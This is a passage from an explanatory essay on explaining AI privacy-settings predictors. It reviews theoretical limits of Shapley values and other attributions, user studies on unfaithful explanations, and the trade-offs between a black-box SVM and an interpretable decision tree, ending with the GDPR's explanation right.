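- Model B's score rises from 0 to 0.8 at an answer of 0.25, then falls steadily to 0 at 0.75 and stays there.

Both models give a score of 0.4 when the answer is 0.5, so both attributions are 0.4. But raising the answer to 0.75 would increase model A's score to 0.6 and reduce model B's to 0. A user who reads a positive attribution as "more of this would raise the score" would be right about model A but wrong about model B, and couldn't tell from the attribution which model produced it.

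The theorem extends this to many inputs and to any question about how the model behaves near the user's answer. Suppose a user looks at an attribution and guesses whether raising an answer would raise or lower the score. Let specificity be the chance of a correct guess that the user can count on for every model whose score rises, and sensitivity the same for every model whose score falls. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

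A coin flip achieves 0.5 for both, and no way of reading the attribution can guarantee a better combination.

The proof assumes that the baseline includes cases outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the set of possible models includes some that behave one way near the user and almost arbitrarily further away. Ordinary neural networks satisfy the second assumption. The proof then keeps the model's behaviour near the user fixed and changes it elsewhere to give the attribution any desired value.

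Bilodeau and colleagues prove the theorem for continuous inputs and say that a similar proof would work for discrete inputs with more than a few values each. A six-point rating probably has enough values. On a three-level scale, every level is within one step of "medium", so the first assumption fails for someone who gave that answer.

This is a worst-case result, so attributions may still work well on the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also calculated how often an attribution has the wrong sign on average. For a family of simple curves, axⁿ − x with a drawn at random, the sign was wrong at least a quarter of the time.

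They then trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For each dataset, they picked 20 cases and moved one input at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range to see how the output changed. Shapley values and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment, both for the direction of the effect and for whether the input had much effect. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data but not on images. Results were similar for changes between 1 and 50 per cent of the range, which includes one step on a six-point scale (20 per cent).

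Small networks on tabular data are the closest match to a setting predictor, so these results are a good reason not to use Shapley values to tell people what would happen if they changed an answer. The problem is less serious for a model whose score never falls when someone becomes more willing to share. The toy SVM has this property, and a developer can build it into a new model. The direction of each answer's effect is then known, though its attribution still doesn't show how much a change would matter.

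Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the simpler approach of running the model. They calculate that about 20,000 runs can show whether a model responds to small changes in ten inputs, with no false alarms and more than 90 per cent of real effects found, as long as the score can't change too abruptly. For a privacy answer on a six-point scale, five runs show what the model would have produced for each of the other ratings, with the remaining answers unchanged.

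*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025) extends the argument to other kinds of explanation. It defines an explanation as informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that could have produced it. By this standard, gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative when the model could be any differentiable function, as are Shapley values and anchors when it could be any decision tree. They become informative under stronger assumptions about the model.

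That is a demanding standard for a privacy tool. Users learn very little about a complicated model as a whole from a counterfactual, but they still learn one true fact about their own suggestion. The result is a better argument against judging whether the whole tool is fair from a few local explanations.

### The dispute over Shapley values

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva argue that even exactly computed Shapley values can rank inputs wrongly. They judge the rankings by a standard from logic, based on the smallest sets of inputs whose values guarantee the model's output whatever the other inputs are. An input is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one such set, and otherwise *irrelevant*.

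*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example of a model with two inputs, each 0 or 1. If the first input is 1, the output is always 1. If the first input is 0, the output is −0.5 when the second is 0 and 1.5 when it is 1. The case to explain is (1, 1), where the output is 1. The first input alone guarantees this output, so the second is irrelevant.

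To compute the Shapley values, take the average output over all combinations that match the case on the known inputs:

| Known inputs | Average output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.75 |
| First only | 1 |
| Second only | 1.25 |
| Both | 1 |

The first input adds 0.25 if it joins first and subtracts 0.25 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 0. The second adds 0.5 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so its value is 0.25. The second input therefore gets all the credit, even though the first settled the output and the second was irrelevant. The credit comes from how the second input affects the output for people whose first input is 0, and this user isn't one of them.

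An irrelevant input can have a larger Shapley value, ignoring signs, than a relevant one, and this is not rare among small models. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, checked the 65,534 functions that have four yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output that is not always the same. In 61.7 per cent of them, this error occurred for at least one of the 16 possible combinations of inputs. In 1.9 per cent, an irrelevant input had the largest value of all for at least one combination. This most serious error occurred in only 1,664 of about 1.05 million combinations across all the functions, or 0.16 per cent.

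Yes-or-no functions may be unlike real models, but the same problem occurs in other kinds of model. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) adds examples from further types of classifier, and the 2026 paper constructs one with continuous inputs and a continuous output. These examples prove that the problem can occur in realistic kinds of model, but they don't show how often it occurs in trained ones.

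The calculations also assume that all combinations of inputs are equally common, which is false for privacy answers. In the two-input example, the first input's value of exactly 0 depends on this assumption. If the inputs are independent and only 30 per cent of people have a 1 on the second, the first input gets some credit. The second still gets more, as it does whenever fewer than three-quarters of people have a 1 on it. More realistic data would therefore reduce the error in this example but not remove it.

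The deeper disagreement is about what "important" means. Létoffé and colleagues call Shapley values misleading when they give an irrelevant input a value other than 0 or give a relevant input 0. Shapley values divide up a change in the average score, which is a different task from identifying relevant inputs, so the examples prove that the two measures of importance can differ. Whether anyone is misled depends on how they read the numbers. A user who sees "your location answer contributed most" will probably assume that location helped to decide the suggestion, and for that reader the criticism is fair.

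Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva no longer reject Shapley values altogether. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) attributes the problem to the rule for scoring a coalition, not to the Shapley formula, and proposes new rules. Under one of them, a coalition scores 1 if its inputs guarantee the output and 0 otherwise. In the two-input example, the first input then gets 1 and the second gets 0. For the toy SVM's user at (1, 0.5), with answers in steps of 0.25, neither answer alone guarantees "allow" but both together do, so each gets 0.5.

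These corrected scores are easy to explain but can be hard to compute. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that deciding whether an input is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple types of classifier, so no measure that always scores irrelevant inputs 0 can be fast in general. A privacy tool with 7,776 combinations can check them all. For larger models, Létoffé and colleagues use a program called nuSHAP, which estimates the scores and may test a guarantee only on a sample of cases, so the guarantee can have exceptions.

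Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP's ranking of inputs with that of the standard SHAP software on 11 datasets. They used rank-biased overlap, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top of the list. Average overlap ranged from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for measurements of iris flowers. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation between the two rankings. That seems too strong for the flower data, although some overlap is inevitable with only four inputs, as it would be for a privacy-settings tool that asks five questions.

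Corrected scores also don't show whether the suggestion was a close call or which answer would change it most easily, which users may want to know. The earlier *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that Shapley values are not naturally suited to what people want from explanations, and that mathematical repairs bring further complications. The corrected scores remove one source of confusion, but a counterfactual answers most users' questions more directly.

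### Why tests of faithfulness conflict

A *deletion test* removes inputs in the order that an explanation ranks them, and a fast fall in the model's score counts as evidence that the explanation is faithful to the model. The tester has to choose what replaces each removed input, so the test has the same problems with baselines and unrealistic mixtures as the explanations it is meant to evaluate.

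The choice of test can determine which explanation of the toy SVM does better. For the user at (1, 0.5), one explanation ranks cookies first and another ranks location first. Setting cookies to 0 lowers the score from 0.392 to −0.592, while setting location to 0 lowers it only to −0.100, so the ranking with cookies first does better. If the tester instead lowers each answer separately by one step of 0.25, the score falls to 0.188 for cookies and 0.124 for location, so the ranking with location first does better.

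A *ground-truth test* compares the explanation with something the tester already knows. One version uses artificial data in which only certain inputs affect the outcome, such as 17 out of 50 in the test by Mohammadi and colleagues. This version is flawed because the tester knows how the data were generated but not what the model learned. The model may miss one of the 17 inputs or pick up a chance pattern in one of the other 33, and an explanation that accurately reported this would get a lower score.

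Another version of the test takes its ground truth from the model itself. For each input, Bilodeau and colleagues made 20 altered copies of a case and recorded the model's outputs. This avoids the gap between data and model, but it tests only the kind of change made in the copies. Shapley values can fail such a test and still pass a deletion test based on large changes, because comparing a case with a distant baseline gives little information about how the model behaves near that case.

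A privacy tool can check the sentence it is about to show without a general test of faithfulness. Two runs of the model are enough to verify "a slightly lower location answer would affect this suggestion more than a slightly lower cookies answer", and one run is enough for "if you had said you would never share your location, the tool would have suggested 'don't allow'". No run can show whether "location was your most important answer" is true, because the sentence doesn't specify a change or a baseline.

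## Do users notice or suffer when an explanation is unfaithful?

A developer can check a counterfactual by running the model once, but a user normally has only the sentence on the screen. If that sentence is false, the user may notice that something is wrong, or may believe it and act on it. Several research groups have deliberately given people bad explanations to see how they react. All the evidence in this section comes from domains other than privacy settings.

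### An experiment with measured errors

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), Baer, Zhang and colleagues varied the faithfulness of an explanation in four steps and measured how well people could predict a classifier's decisions from it. The 200 participants looked at wavy lines, each 200 points long, and predicted whether an AI would put each line in class A or class B. The researchers had added a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) 30 points wide somewhere in each line. The rest of the line varied at random and had peaks and valleys of similar size, so the added one was hard to find by eye.

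A heatmap marked the part of the line that supposedly determined the decision. It showed where to look but not whether a peak there meant A or B, so participants had to work out the rule themselves. For one group, the heatmap fully covered the added feature. For the other three, the researchers slid it sideways until only 85, 70 or 55 per cent of it overlapped the feature. The heatmaps looked equally convincing in all four groups.

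In this forward simulation, each participant made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 without. Only the second 20 counted towards the result. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50 per cent.

Baer and colleagues simulated the classifier rather than training one because they needed to know its exact rule to make a heatmap that was 70 per cent right. With a real network, they would have had to estimate faithfulness using tests that can contradict each other. They chose abstract lines because people in earlier studies with photographs could often recognise the object themselves and predict the output even when the heatmap was poor.

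This control makes the experiment less realistic. Real attribution methods make other kinds of error, such as scattered noise or a consistent bias towards one input, and real models usually follow more complicated rules. The simulated classifier also never made a mistake, so a heatmap that was right about the classifier was also right about the task. That is not guaranteed in a privacy tool, where the classifier may be wrong.

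### How much worse did people predict?

| Overlap with the true feature | Participants | Average accuracy | Participants who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Baer and colleagues planned five comparisons and ran two tests on each. They used the first to look for any drop in accuracy and the second to check whether they could rule out a drop of 10 percentage points or more, which is two extra mistakes in 20 predictions. A p-value below 0.05 counts as a positive result on either test.

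| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% confidence interval | p, any drop | p, drop smaller than 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% against 100% | −6.6 | −14.8 to 1.7 | 0.059 | 0.206 |
| 70% against 100% | −14.6 | −22.2 to −7.0 | < 0.001 | 0.886 |
| 55% against 100% | −16.5 | −24.0 to −9.0 | < 0.001 | 0.956 |
| 70% against 85% | −8.1 | −14.2 to −1.9 | 0.006 | 0.267 |
| 55% against 70% | −1.9 | −7.0 to 3.2 | 0.232 | 0.001 |

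People clearly predicted worse at 70 and 55 per cent overlap than with fully faithful heatmaps. The comparison between 85 and 100 per cent was inconclusive, because the interval includes both no loss and a loss of about three correct predictions in 20. The researchers found no further drop between 70 and 55 per cent and could rule out a large one. They interpret this pattern as a threshold between 100 and 70 per cent, below which explanations stop helping.

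The pattern also fits a steady decline in accuracy that stops when people are reduced to guessing. Accuracy was 69.0 per cent at full overlap and 54.4 per cent at 70 per cent overlap. A straight line between those points gives 61.7 per cent at 85 per cent overlap, very close to the 62.5 per cent that Baer and colleagues measured. Participants at 70 per cent overlap were only 4.4 points above chance, so a further drop of 10 points would have put them below chance. The experiment therefore shows that a moderately unfaithful heatmap was nearly useless for this task, but it isn't good evidence that people tolerate small errors up to some limit.

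The point at which a heatmap becomes useless probably also depends on the shape of the feature. A heatmap that has shifted sideways by almost half its width shows little more than one side of a peak or valley. A rising slope could be the left side of a peak or the right side of a valley, so it doesn't help the user identify the class. An explanation based on five privacy answers can't shift sideways, so it is more likely to name the wrong answer or put two answers in the wrong order. Nobody has measured how much these mistakes matter.

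### Good predictions, poor descriptions and misplaced confidence

Participants averaged 69 per cent with fully faithful heatmaps, but they fell into two rather different groups. Of the 51 participants, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 decisions correctly, while many of the others did little better than guessing. With 70 or 55 per cent overlap, nobody got more than 15 right. Lower faithfulness mostly reduced the number of people who worked out the task, rather than lowering everyone's score slightly.

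People who predicted the AI well did not always know its rule. When Baer and colleagues asked the 23 good predictors what pattern the AI used, 12 described the peaks and valleys, 9 described something else, and 2 had found no pattern. Some may have learned to respond to the right shape without being able to describe it. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the coloured areas, not the line underneath. The format of the explanation may have hindered them more than any inaccuracy in it.

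Participants also rated how well they understood the AI. With full overlap, 59 per cent agreed that they understood how it worked. This fell to 40 per cent at 70 per cent overlap and 37 per cent at 55 per cent overlap, though most people in those two groups were close to guessing. The ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when the heatmaps were fully faithful (0.28 to 0.43, depending on the question), but most correlations were close to zero in the other groups. A developer who collected only ratings would therefore learn least about users' understanding when the explanations were unfaithful.

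Baer and colleagues had no group without heatmaps, so we can't tell whether the unfaithful explanations were useless or harmful. People who saw badly placed heatmaps may have done as poorly as they would have with no help, or the heatmaps may have distracted them from a pattern that some would have found.

### Do people trust false explanations less?

*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) included a group that saw no explanations. Participants judged whether 15 tweets were offensive, first on their own and then again while seeing a classifier's output. The researchers used three classifiers, which labelled 97, 76 and 3 per cent of tweets correctly. The worst was a copy of the best, trained on reversed labels.

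Some participants saw four highlighted words per tweet that had strongly influenced the classifier. Others saw four random words highlighted, and the rest saw no highlights. To check that the influential words were a more faithful explanation, Papenmeier and colleagues ran each classifier on the four highlighted words alone. The influential words reproduced its original output in at least 97 per cent of cases, and the random words did so in 72 to 77 per cent. Half the tweets were offensive, so a rate above 70 per cent means that even random words carried some information about the output.

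The table gives the average results for the 286 people with valid answers. The last column shows how often people switched from a correct judgment to the classifier's incorrect one, as a share of their opportunities to do so.

| Classifier accuracy | Highlighted words | Reported trust | Reported understanding (out of 5) | Followed into a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | None | 3.0 | 4.1 | 6% |
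| 97% | Truthful | 2.7 | 3.9 | 36% |
| 97% | Random | 2.7 | 3.7 | 17% |
| 76% | None | 2.6 | 3.7 | 11% |
| 76% | Truthful | 2.6 | 3.8 | 12% |
| 76% | Random | 2.2 | 2.9 | 13% |
| 3% | None | 2.0 | 2.9 | 9% |
| 3% | Truthful | 1.9 | 2.5 | 7% |
| 3% | Random | 2.0 | 2.5 | 7% |

The classifier's accuracy affected reported trust more than the highlights did. Highlighting random words significantly lowered trust in the classifier with 76 per cent accuracy, so people sometimes react to a nonsensical explanation. But people reported the same trust in the most accurate classifier whether its highlights were truthful or random, and more trust when it had no highlights. For the least accurate classifier, the highlights made no clear difference.

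Truthful highlights made people most likely to follow the best classifier when it was wrong, even though they reported less trust in it than people who saw no highlights. This result rests on few decisions, because the classifier made about one mistake in each set of 15 tweets and each group had roughly 32 people. The gap between 36 and 6 per cent therefore comes to about ten people. If the effect is real, a faithful explanation can increase overreliance, probably because highlights that make sense on most tweets make the occasional mistake more believable.

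People can also lose trust in a system because of a true explanation. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust and Perceived System*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) had 60 students review a simulated program that told cats from dogs. Some students saw highlights on eyes, ears and paws, and others saw highlights on the background or plain patches of fur. Those who saw the odd highlights underestimated the program's accuracy, although they had watched it classify 40 images. Sensible highlights did not lead students to overestimate its accuracy.

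Nourani and colleagues stress that an odd explanation may still be faithful, since a classifier might really be using the grass behind a dog. People in this experiment judged whether the explanation made sense to them, not whether it described the program. Their doubts could still be useful. For example, the SVM that sorted newsgroup posts by words like "Posting" depended on a quirk of its data, so anyone who distrusted it after seeing a truthful explanation would have been right.

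### Explanations without content

If people judge explanations by how sensible they sound, an empty one might work as well as a real one. The idea comes from a 1978 experiment by Langer and colleagues, summarised by Papenmeier and colleagues. People were more willing to grant a small request when it came with a reason, even an uninformative one. When granting the request had larger consequences, they were more attentive and an informative reason worked better.

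In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) compared real explanations, empty ones and none in a program that recommends food. They found similar levels of trust for real and empty explanations, but with only 30 people in three groups, they could easily have missed a substantial difference. Later results are mixed. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), which reviews several of these studies, describes one in which empty explanations greatly increased agreement with an AI, and another in which they raised trust only when people thought the explanation came from a human.

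A privacy tool with a language model could easily produce explanations more persuasive than an empty reason. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people whether old Eurovision songs had come first or last, then showed them predictions from a fake AI that was right half the time. Half the participants also got a fluent explanation written by ChatGPT. The researchers had picked a random line of the lyrics and told ChatGPT that this line had influenced the prediction most.

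People who saw these explanations were less likely to follow the AI and more critical of its performance, but they reported more trust in it. Both the drop in following and the rise in trust are tentative findings. Only 31 participants completed the trust questionnaire. The group with explanations had also judged the songs more accurately before seeing any AI output (70 per cent correct against 63) and had taken longer to do so, so they may have had better reasons to keep their own answers.

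### When a bad explanation comes with good advice

Whether people make the wrong decision matters more than trust. The clearest test is to keep the advice correct and change only the explanation. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) did this in *Don't Be Fooled*, where 160 people had to classify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. The language model GPT-4o supplied the advice and the explanations. The incorrect explanations referred to things visible in the picture but described the features of a different style.

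| Support | Accuracy with support | Accuracy afterwards, without support | Reported trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 46.3% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 44.7% |
| Advice and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 48.8% |
| Advice and incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 47.1% |

The advice was always right, so anyone who received it and made a mistake had failed to follow it. People with incorrect explanations made such mistakes in 14 per cent of cases, compared with 7.5 per cent for people with correct ones, a statistically significant difference. This suggests that some people noticed a mismatch between explanation and advice, or at least felt less sure, and wrongly rejected the advice. Yet people who saw incorrect explanations reported nearly as much trust in the AI as those who saw correct ones.

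Spitzer and colleagues also conclude that incorrect explanations leave people worse at the task afterwards, which they call a misinformation effect, but their evidence for this is weaker. In the final test without AI, people who had seen incorrect explanations did not score significantly lower than those who had seen correct ones (p = 0.085), so the planned hypothesis was not supported. Their scores were also about the same as those of people who had received only advice. However, they scored significantly lower than the advice-only group when asked to describe the three styles (54.6 against 62.4 per cent). They may have picked up wrong ideas about the styles that did little harm to their judgments.

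The damage may depend on what people already know. In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023), 83 experts and 53 non-experts identified birds with an AI that was right half the time. Participants saw either a short description of the bird or three similar pictures, and half of these explanations did not fit the species the AI had named. Non-experts got 49.3 per cent of the birds right after seeing the AI's output when the pictures fitted, and 36.7 per cent when they did not. The gap was smaller for descriptions, at 48.8 against 42.9 per cent. Experts did better than the AI alone even when the explanations did not fit. Words like "definitely" or "might be" had no significant effect on either group's reliance on the AI.

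Pictures that matched the AI's answer could mislead experts more than pictures that did not, because three matching pictures made a wrong answer look well supported. When an expert had identified a bird correctly and the AI had got it wrong, the expert kept the right answer in 57 per cent of cases if the pictures did not match the species the AI named, but in only 29 per cent if they did.

Morrison and colleagues call pictures incorrect if they don't fit the AI's output, but an incorrect picture isn't necessarily unfaithful. A program chose the pictures by finding the training images whose features, as the model represented them, were most similar to the new photo's. Three pictures of three other species were therefore a fairly reliable sign that the model had trouble telling the species apart. Similarly, a setting predictor might explain an SVM's suggestion by describing similar people.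 If some of them chose the opposite setting, a designer may want to hide them to make the explanation tidier, but that would remove a warning the user could have acted on.

### Are small gains in faithfulness wasted on users?

The experiment with heatmaps doesn't show whether researchers put too much effort into making explanations slightly more faithful. That would be true only if people did equally well with more and less faithful explanations within some range, and real methods fell within that range. The comparison between 85 and 100 per cent faithfulness didn't rule out a loss of nearly 15 points in people's performance, and Baer and colleagues note that it's unclear where current methods would fall on their scale, because different tests of faithfulness give different values.

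The researchers could rule out a large difference between 55 and 70 per cent faithfulness, but that result is not very reassuring. Improvement within that range didn't help because the explanation was still too poor to use, which is an argument for larger improvements. The evidence better supports the conclusion that faithfulness alone is not enough. More than half of the people with fully faithful heatmaps got fewer than 16 of 20 predictions right, and a clearer format might have helped them more than any further gain in accuracy.

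### Does it matter more because users miss the errors?

The opposite conclusion is that developers have to take more care over faithfulness because users can't check it. This follows only if people often miss errors and are misled by the ones they miss. There is reasonable evidence that people miss errors. Many people shown badly placed heatmaps thought they understood the AI, and people shown incorrect explanations of buildings trusted it about as much as those shown correct ones. But people do notice some errors. They reacted to random highlights when the classifier was mediocre, and bird experts made good use of pictures that did not fit.

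It is less certain that users suffer from errors they don't notice. Incorrect explanations led people to reject good advice about buildings, but they may have rejected it because they noticed a conflict. An unnoticed error could also be harmless if nobody uses the explanation. To find out, researchers would need to compare people who see a false but plausible explanation with people who see none, and record what they believe about the model and what they decide.

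Both conclusions can be true, since one is about how much a small improvement helps the average user and the other is about who has to catch mistakes. The first matters little in practice for a tool with five questions, because checking a counterfactual takes so little effort that a developer saves almost nothing by accepting a slightly false one.

The most worrying errors in explanations are the plausible ones. Suppose a tool also uses age, and suggests "don't allow" to a woman of 70 mainly because of her age. She might well object if she were given a faithful explanation. But a false explanation based on her cautious answer about location would fit what she knows about herself, so she would have no reason to question it.

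## Should a privacy tool explain a black box or use an interpretable model?

A developer can rule out plausible but false explanations by replacing the black box with an interpretable model, whose calculation is itself the explanation. Rudin argues that developers should do this for important decisions whenever an interpretable model performs as well. The usual objections are that it often performs worse and that ordinary people may not be able to follow it. Löbner and colleagues built an interpretable model that predicts privacy settings. They reported figures on its accuracy but none on whether users can follow it.

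### Rudin's argument

Rudin thinks black boxes are usually not much more accurate than interpretable models, at least for data tables whose columns mean something to people, such as ages or survey answers. If so, there is little gain in accuracy to make up for post hoc explanations that, she claims, must be wrong somewhere. Many quite different models tend to fit such data about equally well, and if there are enough of them, at least one is probably simple. This is expected of typical datasets but is not a theorem, and finding the simple model can take experts a lot of work.

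Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate the risk of re-arrest. It can use more than 100 pieces of information about a defendant. Rudin compares it with a list of three rules that uses only age, sex and the number of previous offences, and predicts re-arrest about as accurately. Anyone entering as much data as COMPAS can use will sometimes make a mistake, which a defendant can't spot from the final score alone but could spot with three short rules.

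Rudin proposes that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable model does equally well. She also suggests a milder rule that would require organisations introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

### The case for keeping the black box

Black boxes are sometimes more accurate than interpretable models. Löbner and colleagues accept that a deep neural network might predict privacy settings better than their own model. A tool that works on photos would lose more accuracy by using an interpretable model, since nobody can write a short list of rules for recognising a baby from pixels.

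*The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) points out that lay people may need an explanation even of a formally interpretable model, because it can be too complex for them. In that case, the developer has given up some accuracy and still has to write explanations.

Rudin's claim about faithfulness is also weaker for a tool with five questions, because the developer can run a black box on all 7,776 combinations of answers and show only counterfactuals that are exactly true. But a predictor with 75 SVMs needs 75 counterfactuals, and each may involve a different answer. A model that places the user in a group has one reason for all its suggestions, so the user has much less to read.

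Finally, Rudin limits her argument to high-stakes decisions, so it may not apply to a privacy setting that a user can reverse in seconds. This objection is good for one setting but weaker for 75 together, because nobody can take back data that a company has already passed on.

Most of these replies are unconvincing if an interpretable model gets only one more setting in 75 wrong than the black box does, but few users would accept ten more errors in exchange for a clearer model.

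### A tree that sorts people into four groups

Löbner and colleagues kept the earlier design, which clusters survey respondents and then assigns each new user to a cluster, but replaced its SVM with a decision tree. All users first answer the same question about sharing cookies and similar session data for behaviour analysis. Each later question depends on the previous answers, and users answer at most five questions. The tool then suggests the average answers of the user's cluster, rounded to whole ratings.

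To choose each question, the algorithm looks for the largest *information gain*, which is the reduction in uncertainty about the user's group. It measures uncertainty by entropy:

H = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

gain = H(before) − Σᵥ (nᵥ/n) H(after answer v)

Here pₖ is the share of people in group k, n is the number of people who reach the question, and nᵥ is the number who give answer v. Entropy is 0 if everyone belongs to the same group and 2 bits if four groups are equally common. For the 10,000 respondents it is 1.63 bits. Questions about cookies or behaviour analysis separated the groups best, and questions about data that a company needs to provide its service separated them worst.

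The researchers named the groups after an established scheme of privacy attitudes. The groups range from "fundamentalists", whose average rating is 1.2 out of 6, through two kinds of "pragmatists" to the "unconcerned", whose average is 4.8. Three groups would have given slightly better predictions, but only with four did one group fit the label "unconcerned". The researchers therefore chose the groups, as well as the tree, partly to make the model understandable.

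Users see their own path through the tree, including each question, their answer, the probability of each group at that point, and where other answers would have led. In one example, the most cautious group is the most likely after two questions, the probabilities are almost even after the third, and one group becomes clearly the most likely only after the last. The user can see that the last answer mattered a great deal.

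Seeing the path would also help a user who is relaxed about cookies only because their browser deletes them every evening. Anyone who answers 6 to the opening question goes straight to the least concerned group and gets suggestions that average nearly 5 out of 6. The display would show that one answer about cookies had decided every other setting. Löbner and colleagues warn that someone might choose 6 by mistake, and suspect that users may distrust such a quick decision.

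The researchers also benefited from being able to read the model. At some points in the tree, nobody in the training data had given a particular answer, so the algorithm used the most likely group from one step earlier. As a result, someone more willing to share could be placed in a more cautious group than someone less willing. Löbner and colleagues found these cases by examining the tree and added branches to correct them. This supports Rudin's view that interpretable models are easier to repair, although a developer could also find such reversals in a small black box by running it on every combination of answers.

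### How much accuracy does the tree lose?

| Predictor | Questions | Accuracy on three levels | Wrong suggestions out of 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 separate SVMs | Five, chosen at random | 85% | 11.3 |
| Clusters and one SVM | Five, chosen at random | 82% | 13.5 |
| Clusters and a decision tree | Up to five, chosen by the tree | 83.33% | 12.5 |
| Always "low" | None | 69.5% | 22.8 |

The tree gets about one more setting wrong per user than the 75 SVMs, and one fewer than the clusters with an SVM. A black box is hard to justify for this task when it gains so little accuracy. Under Rudin's milder rule, a provider that offered the 75 SVMs would have to report that an interpretable model did nearly as well.

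However, the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the SVMs' figures are averages over random sets of questions, whereas the tree uses informative ones. An SVM with well-chosen questions might do better than 85 per cent. On the other hand, the SVMs learned from 9,000 people, while the tree learned from 5,000 and used another 2,500 for pruning. A proper test would train both on the same people and select informative questions for each.

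On the full six-level scale, the tree is 68.87 per cent accurate, which means it gets about 23 of 75 ratings wrong, compared with 45 for a program that always answers "strongly disagree". It does much worse for the two less cautious groups than for the other two. In the least concerned group, its accuracy is 51.66 per cent, or about 36 wrong ratings per person. This is partly because cautious people mostly give the same low ratings, which makes them easy to predict. The SVMs may have had the same difficulty, but Löbner and colleagues don't report their results by group, so we can't attribute this weakness to the use of an interpretable model.

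People whom the tree wrongly places in the least concerned group are at greater risk, because they get suggestions that are too permissive. Of the 2,500 people in the test set, 38 belonged to this group, and the tree classified 33 of them correctly. If it had also put 1 in 100 of the others there, about 25 people would have been misplaced, or 43 per cent of everyone it put in the group. The researchers did find low *precision* for this group, meaning that many of the people placed in it belonged elsewhere, but they warn that the figure is unreliable because the group is so small.

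The probabilities on the path could hide this problem. The researchers added artificial cases to the training data, which made all four groups equally large. The display therefore starts by giving each group a probability of 25 per cent, although only about 1.5 per cent of people belong to the smallest. If later steps use the same data, as they appear to, that group's later probabilities are too high as well. The entropy that Löbner and colleagues report for the two least cautious groups implies that one is about 15 times as large as the other. A displayed probability of 90 per cent for the smaller group, with 10 per cent for the larger, would then correspond to only about 38 per cent among real people, even though the display reports the tree's output accurately. A developer can correct the probabilities by reweighting the groups to their true sizes.

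### The smaller tree

The final tree has 159 nodes, too many to show on one screen. Löbner and colleagues also tried cutting every branch that ended with fewer than 50 people, which left 33 nodes. This lowered the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall (the share of a group's members that the tree finds), from 79.9 to 77.62. They rejected the smaller tree because they felt they could not justify the drop.

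That decision is open to question in a project that aimed for interpretability. The F1 score measures how well the tree assigns people to groups, but users care whether the suggested settings are right. Suppose the smaller tree put three more people in every hundred into the wrong group, and half of the 75 suggestions each of them received became wrong. The average user would get only about one more wrong suggestion. Most of those errors could still fall on the least concerned group, whose branches are the most likely to contain few people. To reduce that risk, a developer could keep those branches and cut the others.

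Whether a 33-node tree is better than a 159-node tree also depends on what users see. Users answer at most five questions with either tree, so someone who looks only at their own path may hardly notice the difference. The smaller tree would help an auditor, a journalist or a curious user check how the tool treats everybody else.

### What the path leaves out

A path through the tree explains why the user is in a group, but not why the tool suggests a particular rating for a setting. That rating comes from the group's average. If a user asks, "Why do you suggest a 2 for sharing my location for recommendations?", the tool also needs to say something like "People in your group gave this an average of 2.1." Unlike a surrogate fitted to an SVM, this explanation would describe exactly how the tool arrived at the rating. The prototype did not yet produce these individual suggestions.

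The average doesn't show how much people in the group disagreed. An average of 2 could mean that nearly all of them chose 2, in which case the suggestion is probably good, or that half chose 1 and half chose 3. A tool could report the share of the group that gave the suggested rating and mark the settings on which the group disagreed most. Unlike a path that is the same for all 75 settings, this would give users a reason to check some suggestions more closely than others.

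Löbner and colleagues believe that both experts and non-experts can understand the paths at a glance, but they did not test this with users. In the earlier experiment with slanted suggestions, some participants criticised the predictor for not showing how it made its decisions, so at least some users want an explanation. Löbner and colleagues recommend a user study as the next step. Such a study should include bad suggestions as well as good ones, because a tidy diagram may persuade people just as fluent text does.

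### Does the law require an explanation?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, clarified this right in case C-203/22, which began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the organisation responsible must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, and it may be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result.

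Surrogates fit the words "actually applied" poorly, because a surrogate describes a different procedure that usually gives the same output. A checked counterfactual fits the judgment better because it shows how different data would have changed the result, but it may not describe the procedure sufficiently. An interpretable model is easier to describe accurately, though publishing a tree with 159 nodes would probably still fail for the same reason that publishing a formula would.

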